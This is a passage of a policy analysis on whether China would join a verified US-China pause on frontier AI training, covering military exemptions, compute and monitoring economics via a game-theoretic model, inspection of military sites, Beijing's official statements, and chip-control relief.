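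How much a military exemption matters depends on what it covers. Soldiers wouldn't need one to use existing models if the pause applied only to training. Letting them adapt those models with secret data would change little, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows everyone some further training. An exemption for training new models would be much more serious. Armies and companies want many of the same abilities, so a model trained to find flaws in enemy software would probably be good at ordinary programming too. The company that built it would also keep the staff and methods when the pause ended.

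The same exemption for both countries could still favour the United States. Suppose each side's armed forces could use 1% of the country's AI chips without limits. China has the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, so its forces would get 46,000. Going by Epoch AI's shares of world compute, the United States has about seven times as many, so its forces would get roughly 330,000. In ninety days at 40% of peak speed, the Chinese chips would do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the American ones about 10^27, twice the compute of Grok 4's training run. The Chinese figures also include chips rented abroad, where an army could hardly run a secret programme.

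Negotiators could instead allow each military the same number of chips. With around 300 H100s, neither could perform much more than 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, so the exemption would be nearly useless for frontier training.

### Pentagon contracts and military-civil fusion

Chinese officials looking for signs of an American military AI programme would find plenty. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help bring AI into national security missions, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for records of these relationships, which Biddle (2026) describes as intimate in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In a companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*,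 he reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

By September 2026, more than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, which now offers military versions of ChatGPT and Grok (ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The Pentagon promises to keep "scaling frontier AI as a force multiplier" and talks of "decision superiority" (Asianet Newsable's *US War Dept launches ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*), but both tools are for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and paperwork. They show that the Pentagon buys commercial models, but are very weak evidence that it trains better ones in secret.

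The Pentagon's classified work is more relevant. Vincent (2026) writes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Tuning normally means adapting a model that a company has already trained, so this is also consistent with the military depending on companies for its frontier models. As long as it does, a pause that stopped those companies would also stop the Pentagon from getting stronger models, unless the agreement let the companies train models for the military.

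The move away from Anthropic followed a dispute in which the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to Claude and insisted on keeping its safeguards, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*. The administration then listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Beijing could take this as proof that an American laboratory's promise to limit military work means little once the government objects. But Anthropic was able to refuse the military in public and challenge the government in court, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba doing the same.

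The American government also has large computers. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training. If engineers could keep it at 40% of peak speed for ninety days, it would do nearly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much as the largest known Chinese training runs. El Capitan isn't meant for AI training, and a real training run might be much less efficient. However, Chinese inspectors would have no way to check whether it was being used for training, and the laboratory would have very good reasons to keep them out.

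Americans have their own reasons for suspicion. Under Xi, China has pursued military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian organisations and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese law also obliges companies to help the intelligence services. An American negotiator might therefore doubt that any Chinese laboratory is purely civilian, and see a defence exemption as a way for Alibaba to keep training. But the Chinese government probably orders its companies and army to work together because they don't do it enough on their own. It isn't clear which country's companies and military have closer ties in practice.

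The PLA doesn't need a contract to use open-weight models. In 2024, researchers linked to it described a military chatbot they had built on one of Meta's Llama models. They could now do the same with a much stronger Chinese model. They would still have that option under a pause, but they couldn't get a new frontier model unless somebody trained one.

Military interest in AI is growing in both America and China. On 30 September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Both ambitions would make generals reluctant to give up better models, though neither requires a secret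 frontier programme.

### What the two governments have agreed about weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included both statements in their public accounts of the meeting.

The newer understanding is much less well documented. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always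 remained under human control, but did not mention military decisions, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the remarks Frudd quotes, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulations, but not of military decisions. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

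Bessent also described it in more than one way. In the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker promise than having a human in every military decision. A defence system that shot down incoming missiles by itself would break the stronger promise, but perhaps not the weaker one. Even the stronger promise might not mean much if a commander had only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Liao worries that commanders will come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war, unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

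More importantly for a pause, neither the 2024 statement nor the 2026 understanding limits what anybody may train. The United States could keep a human in charge of every missile and still build a far stronger military model than China's. Bessent made the same distinction, saying that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must stay ahead. The understanding is some evidence that the two leaders can discuss military AI, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

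### Chinese objections to inspection

During the 1990s talks on a nuclear test ban, China objected to letting one country's intelligence trigger an inspection of another, because American satellites and sensors could collect far more than Chinese ones. It eventually accepted a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on national intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and supports independent checking by both the United States and China. Chinese negotiators could raise the same objection, though Chinese intelligence is much better now.

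China's concern for its sovereignty is separate from its doubts about American good faith. Its AI safety framework asks for respect for national sovereignty, which could be grounds for refusing foreign inspectors even if Beijing had nothing to hide. Chinese diplomats can cite the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 as reasons to doubt American promises. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the relationship depended on concrete action to carry out what they had agreed. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the Global Times that Washington needed to deal with the friction caused by its new chip rule, issued three days before the meeting. The rule concerns trade, not secret programmes, but it may affect whether Beijing believes the next American promise.

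American officials also have reasons to distrust China. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It might likewise suspend AI inspections during an unrelated dispute.

Trump would probably object to inspections too. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. An international team in a classified American data centre would presumably count as such regulation. If Washington kept inspectors out, China could not test whether its fear of a secret programme was justified.

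### Gan's agreement game

Gan, whose catch-up equation gave the figure of 12 months, also asks when two rivals would keep a pause going voluntarily. In his example, each country gets 1 unit of value from surviving and another 4 from full strategic control. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, so survival is worth 3 to each. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Gan then assumes a chance of catastrophe for each outcome:

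- **Both pause (10%):** each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Both race (40%):** each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- **One breaks out and the other never responds (20%):** the country that breaks out gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Gan chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured how much either government values survival or control. The result depends more on the order of the values than on their size. Both countries prefer a pause to a race, but each would do even better by breaking the pause while the other kept it. Without monitoring, both would therefore race.

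The payoffs also show a problem with a defence exemption, though Gan doesn't discuss one. If the American military used it fully and China's did not, China would get 0.6, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. If both used it fully, they would still be racing, and would also be paying for inspections of their civilian data centres.

Monitoring works by making a breakout risky. Suppose the other country finds out in time with probability q. It then resumes development, and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

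1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. That is surprisingly low, because the cheater stands to gain only 0.7 but could lose 1.5. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which might be too often for a government that fears permanent defeat. To reduce that to 10%, the two countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would pay for.

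The upper limit depends on how much monitoring the countries will accept. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would reveal a secret programme, and assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27 times that rate. Before that loss, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At the start, when a follower would need 12 months to catch up, a rate of 0.032 is enough to reach the 32% chance. That rate lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving it 0.64 better off than in a race.

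The cost then rises, because a secret programme that starts later takes less time to catch up, so inspectors have less time to find it. The table uses Gan's figures, with the last two columns calculated from them.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost to each country | Gain left over racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
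| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The gap between their models would be the same as on the first day.

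The date when support would end depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall at month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its own development after discovering a breakout, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the pause could never begin. Verified safety research in both countries would extend the pause to month 25.5 by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

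The threat to resume development also has to be believable. It is in Gan's example, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But he also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Early in the pause, the leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so monitoring would not deter cheating. Countries would support the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

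### If the United States breaks out

Gan calculates how long a secret programme by the follower would take to succeed, but doesn't do the same for the leader. He instead assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to a secret American advance, however long the pause had lasted. This is a large omission when judging whether China should sign, because China would fear an American breakout most.

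A Chinese breakout would have an obvious milestone, the moment China reached the frozen American level. An American programme would already be past that point when it started, so somebody has to make the difficult calculation of how much further ahead it must get before China can no longer respond.

In a separate exercise, Gan varies how much progress the United States would need for a decisive lead. If it needs as much as it could make in 12 months at full speed, growing compute leaves China 7 months to respond after one year of pausing and 3.9 months after two. Support for the agreement then ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. By the same formula, if six months of progress were decisive, China's time to respond would be too short from the start and no pause could begin. Support lasts until month 18.9 only if the United States needs at least 15.5 months' worth of progress.

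The assumption that control would be split equally is also generous to China. If the United States expected 60% of the control after a race because it has more chips, a race would be worth less to China, but the United States would also gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. Support for a pause would end at month 2.9.

Gan's payoffs also give a rough estimate of how much distrust an agreement could survive. If the American military had a secret programme that inspectors would never find, China would get 0.6 from a pause instead of 2.5. At the start, a pause without such a programme leaves China 0.64 better off than a race, so China should sign only if it puts the chance of a secret programme below 0.64/1.9, or about 34%. The limit falls to 16% after a year and about 2% by month 18. These figures are only as reliable as the payoffs behind them, but they suggest that China might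 reasonably join a pause and later leave it without having learned anything new about the Americans.

Finally, Gan counts only the money and effort of monitoring. He notes that inspections can also threaten a country's security by exposing its secrets, but he leaves this harm out. It would be greatest at military sites. If exposure did each country harm equivalent to 0.3, the agreement would end after about a year, even if inspectors could go anywhere.

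### What inspectors could learn about military sites

Under most proposals, each government would declare its data centres and inspectors would visit them, but a secret programme would be at an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies could probably find a very large one. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. But a site with 3,200 would need only about 4.5 megawatts and could still do 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. Many military bases already have secret buildings and use a lot of electricity, so these would not prove that anyone was training a model there.

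Chip counts would limit how much could be hidden. Inspectors could subtract the chips at declared sites from the total the factories had made to find the most that anybody could be using in secret. The total would have to be very accurate, though. An undercount of 1% would hide the same 330,000 American or 46,000 Chinese H100-equivalents as the exemption described earlier, so the same percentage error would worry China more. Present estimates are far less accurate. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips in China spans more than a million.

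Each country would also depend on records that the other side controlled. China would have to trust Nvidia's sales figures and the production figures of TSMC in Taiwan, and the United States would have to trust figures from SMIC.

Inspectors with continuous physical access to a data centre would learn the most, because they might be able to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have this access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. Such mechanisms might eventually show that a military chip was only running existing models, without revealing what the models were for. Until then, inspectors might see information unrelated to the pause, such as which targets an army was studying.

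The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, has a procedure for this problem. A member can demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host can protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. This works reasonably well for chemical weapons because a sample from a drain can reveal a nerve agent even when the equipment is covered. It would work badly for AI because logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

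It might be more realistic to leave military sites closed and monitor what goes in. Inspectors could check chip deliveries at the gate, measure the electricity supply and enforce a limit on the number of chips inside. They would miss a small programme and would not know what the permitted chips were doing, but they could rule out a large cluster without seeing military secrets. A low limit would matter more than knowing exactly how the military used the chips it was allowed.

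People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, since a frontier programme needs many skilled staff who would otherwise work elsewhere. China has an advantage here because American journalists can sue the Pentagon for its contracts, while nobody can sue the PLA for its own. But this evidence can be slow to emerge. Biddle published his records more than a year after the Pentagon hired the four companies, and in Gan's example even a follower that cheated on the first day of a pause would have caught up by then.

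## What Beijing's statements on development, security and sanctions imply for joining

Beijing has never published terms for joining a pause, and nobody has formally asked it to join one. But Chinese officials have described for three years the international AI rules they would accept, and since November they have also had a new American chip rule to object to. Their statements give a fair idea of what Chinese negotiators would ask for, but much less of what they would offer in return.

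### Development before restraint

Xi Jinping announced the oldest of the main texts, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023 at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road investment programme. The Initiative asks governments to "put equal emphasis on development and security" and says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese officials use "unilateral coercive measures" for both sanctions, which punish named companies or countries, and export controls.

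The UN General Assembly declared development a human right in 1986, with only the United States voting against. Beijing's demands imply that if countries now need AI to develop, a government that withholds AI chips from another is interfering with that right. The ministry also wants security to be "common", which in Chinese usage means that no country should make itself safer at another's expense. On this view, Washington can't ask China to stop training for everyone's security while keeping it short of chips for American security.

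The later texts focus more on poorer countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them build AI capacity. Washington gave up little by supporting it, because the resolution isn't binding and leaves out military AI. A year later, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan in Shanghai, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and complained that AI chips were in short supply. Xi spoke at the organisation's launch this July.

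Nobody wrote these texts with a pause in mind, but they suit some terms much better than others.

| What Chinese officials ask for | Terms that would suit them | Terms they would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop AI | A common ceiling at or above the American level | A lower limit for China than for the United States |
| No unilateral coercive measures | A pause with relief from the chip controls | A pause that leaves the November rule in force |
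| AI technology on open-source terms | Freedom to publish weights | A ban on publishing weights |
| Precautions graded by risk | Limits on dangerous abilities such as hacking | One FLOP limit for every large training run |
| A central role for the United Nations | A treaty open to every country | A bargain among Washington and its allies |

Beijing's statements are harder to apply to a low common ceiling, such as the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. This ceiling would give both countries the same rights on paper while keeping China about six months behind. Beijing could cite its own texts either to accept the limit as equal in law or to reject it as unequal in effect.

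Liu Bochao, an official at the industry ministry, called common development the foundation for cooperation on governance. According to Global Times, he asked how countries could move on to governing AI jointly "if barriers and mistrust already persist in the development process".

### The replies of 17 November

Two Chinese ministries responded to the new chip rule the day after Washington announced it. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). CNA reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised only to safeguard China's "legitimate rights and interests".

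The Commerce Ministry's wording probably doesn't mean that Beijing now regards rented chips as a matter of sovereignty, although it sounds that way. Both phrases resemble the opening article of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which gives officials a legal basis for retaliation. When Washington threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, the ministry itself used the milder phrase. It may have chosen stronger words in November because the rule was more than a threat, but Guo used the milder ones about the same rule on the same day.

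Beijing has made this complaint before. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry objected to American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. According to China Daily (2025), the ministry said Washington was depriving other countries of their "right to develop" advanced chips and AI. So Chinese officials already apply the general language of 2023 to specific export controls, and they would presumably do so in negotiations over a pause.

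China's Ministry of Commerce sometimes carries out its threats. Its *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission* announces retaliation for a series of other American restrictions. In November, though, the ministry made its threat conditional and asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", without threatening to leave the AI talks.

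### A refusal, a price or an appeal to poorer countries

These demands could be a polite way of refusing. Washington shows no sign of giving up its chip controls, so a government that wanted to avoid an agreement could safely insist on their removal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who is generally sympathetic to Beijing's position, admits in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for its AI talks with Washington. If Beijing wanted a deal, it would probably be clearer about its terms. Asia Times (2026) also describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Anyone who believes that has little reason to make concessions to get the controls eased.

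Or the demands could be an opening position in a negotiation, with China offering restraint in exchange for access to chips. Before the September talks, the social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set its two conditions, that Washington separate security threats from competition and apply any rules to its own companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the Chinese side also proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That is closer to an offer than anything in the 2023 text. Liu's question also implies that joint governance could follow once the barriers were removed.

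The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the condition about American companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. Washington has also restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework. Chinese officials could reply that they can't check the framework because Washington hasn't published it.

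The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for trading technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, and in return other members promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology. The trade is harder with AI because a chip used in a hospital can later help train a model. More importantly, no Chinese official has proposed such an exchange. Liu suggests that removing barriers would lead to cooperation on governance, but that could mean a training limit or only more meetings.

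The third possibility is that Beijing is mainly addressing developing countries. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July. An article carried by East View Press warns that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries". It lists Chinese help such as translation software for earthquake relief in Myanmar and weather-warning systems for Djibouti and Mongolia. Officials in Djibouti would probably interpret an equal right to develop AI as a promise of assistance. They cannot train a frontier model, so a frontier pause would barely affect that right.

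This last reading best explains the texts of 2023 to 2025, because those were the countries Beijing was trying to win over. It also makes the texts weak evidence about a pause. For 2026, Beijing's actions are more useful evidence than its wording. In September it agreed to an AI incident channel while the chip controls stayed in place. In November, two days after the Commerce Ministry threatened retaliation, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risks. So Beijing doesn't insist on relief before it will talk. It may well insist on relief before it stops training, which would be a much bigger concession, but Washington hasn't tested this.

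### What relief would be worth

The November rule is the obvious thing to trade. If it blocks all the chips that the Institute for Progress expected China to rent by the end of 2027, lifting it would add 2.8 million H100-equivalents to the 6 million China would otherwise have, an increase of 47%. By the earlier rule of thumb, Chinese developers would then be just under two months closer to the United States when training resumed. During a pause, they could use the chips only for inference and permitted research.

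The gain in money is harder to estimate. At September's average Chinese rent of 82,500 yuan a month for eight H100s, renting 2.8 million H100s would cost about 350 billion yuan a year. Chinese companies would gain only the chips' value to them above the rent they paid. If that extra value were a fifth of the rent, an invented figure, relief would be worth about 70 billion yuan ($10 billion) a year.

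In its first year, relief from the rental rule would more than cover the 61 billion yuan of equipment value that a halt might strand. But it would be worth only a sixth of the 420 billion yuan a year that a five-year halt could cost the Chinese economy by its fifth year, in one of the earlier examples. The relief might therefore compensate China for a short halt, but not for a long one if Beijing expects large economic gains from better models.

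Permission to buy more of Nvidia's H200 chips may give China little reason to join a pause. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry, according to Reuters. Newer Nvidia chips might be more tempting. Chip-making machines would probably appeal most, because China can't yet make the most advanced ones itself.

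| Form of relief | What China would get | What Washington could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Compute quickly, without having to buy it | All of it, within months |
| Buying chips | Compute it could keep for several years | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Buying chip-making machines | Better chips of its own for a decade or more | Spare parts, servicing and future sales |

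Beijing would most want the relief that Washington could least easily withdraw, and Washington would want the reverse.

Relief would also undo much of what Washington wants from the controls. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If an administration offered chips in exchange for a pause, China would come out of the pause with more hardware than it would otherwise have had. Americans who expect the controls to widen their lead would object to giving up both the training and the controls.

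This objection is weaker while a pause is in force. If inspectors can verify a halt, no Chinese company can legally train a stronger model, however many chips it owns, so the halt achieves the main purpose of the controls. The risk returns when the halt ends, and Washington would also worry in the meantime about military use of existing models. Rented chips in Malaysia are the least dangerous concession for the United States. Inspectors could count them without entering China, and the owner could cut off Chinese users if China broke the agreement, which is also why Chinese negotiators would dislike the arrangement.

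### How long relief would last

American officials can change chip policy quickly. The November rule took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security published it. In the same document, the bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which was less than two years old (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)). Some earlier relief was temporary. In November 2025 the bureau suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklists to the affiliates of listed companies (GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025)).

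US policy also depends on who can influence the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks divisions inside the administration are driving the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Jensen Huang, the chip industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over his affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying. Washington announced the rule four days later. By 23 November Huang had his job back, and Trump confirmed that he had worked privately for Huang's return (TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026)). Huang's return might lead to looser controls, but a Chinese negotiator would be unwise to base a five-year agreement on that possibility.

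Congress could make it harder for Trump to promise China relief from export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats intend to press for strict chip controls once the new Congress meets in January. If Congress wrote the controls into law without letting the president waive them, Trump could no longer offer to remove them on his own.

The timing would favour the United States in a dispute. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to give a year's notice to leave, whereas Washington could reinstate a chip rule in a day. China could lose its relief from chip controls immediately and remain bound for another year. Its negotiators would therefore want the right to suspend China's obligations as soon as relief ended, or else chips delivered in advance. American negotiators would then worry that China would take the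 chips and leave.

Small instalments would limit what either side could lose. Washington could, for example, license the rental of a set number of chips for every six months of verified halt. The two governments already bargain by suspending trade restrictions for short periods. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, and the two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January. But these arrangements are easier to manage than a pause, because each government can check at the border whether the other is complying.

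### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, last held in May 2024. Xiao wanted both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

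*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the White House and Beijing published on their AI talks. The White House, using Trump's term for AI, called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The quoted passages otherwise nearly match. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session by or in November. Neither passage mentions the speed of development or export controls.

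CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and again asked for a central United Nations role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent expected later sessions to cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters.

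The governments then did roughly what Xiao had warned against. Washington announced its chip rule on 16 November, when officials were due to hold the first session of the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the disagreement over hardware would probably affect the discussion. Neither The Straits Times' report from Shenzhen nor EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) mentions a session taking place. If none did, the governments missed the first deadline they had set themselves.

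Global Times reported that Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements to watch, according to VOA, and rejected global regulation. In the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is therefore hard to believe, unless the guardrails are only the military understanding that Bessent described the next day.

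Trump's objection to global rules clashes with China's wish for the United Nations to be in charge. The two presidents may be able to work around this, because both have accepted a dialogue between just their two countries. They could negotiate limits there and open the agreement to others later. Trump would still have to accept limits on American companies, which he has shown no interest in doing.

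Chinese specialists don't expect much from the summits either. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's three, but told The Straits Times that summits were unlikely to substantively change relations. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A plan could at least give the dialogue a timetable.

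### Five proposals for the talks

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for them. Only the first clearly appears in what the governments announced.

| Proposal | In the September announcements |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Yes, as the incident channel |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI | No |
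| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Partly: a dialogue with a date, but on risks and benefits |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | No |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | No, each government issued its own text |

The definition would matter most for a pause. The Center wanted it to start narrow and expand later, and to cover threats serious enough to require both countries to slow down. The definition would also address the CCTV-linked account's demand that Washington separate security from competition. If both governments agreed, for example, that an AI system able to copy itself out of a laboratory was a genuine threat, Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss a limit on such systems as containment.

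Sharing safety research would be an easy gain for China. The Center argues that keeping better methods of controlling AI secret gives a country no lasting competitive advantage and only makes it more likely that someone else builds an uncontrollable model. It thinks the United States should publish some of this work even if China publishes nothing, since Chinese developers could build the methods into their open-weight models. But some of those methods might also make models more useful, so American companies may not want to publish everything.

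None of the proposals involves chips. The Center wants negotiators to avoid spending all their time on distillation and export controls, and a column in Jewish World Review likewise argues that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Keeping chip disputes separate is sensible when the goal is a telephone line or a shared definition, since China would give up almost nothing. It would be much harder in talks on a pause, because Beijing would be giving up training runs and its officials have said for three years that they see technology barriers and AI governance as one subject.

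### The G20 meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's Doral resort near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). The summit is an unlikely place to negotiate worldwide AI rules. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had removed much of the substance from the agenda. Washington has since decided not to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, so that it can focus on a few economic priorities (Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026)).

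A bargain over chips is more plausible. Garcia Herrero thinks Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" before the summit to stop further controls, while holding off on new restrictions on rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need from China. If that worked, Beijing would have shown it can get relief by trading minerals and tariffs. It would then have less reason to offer a pause in return for relief, since a pause would hurt China more and Trump hasn't asked for one.
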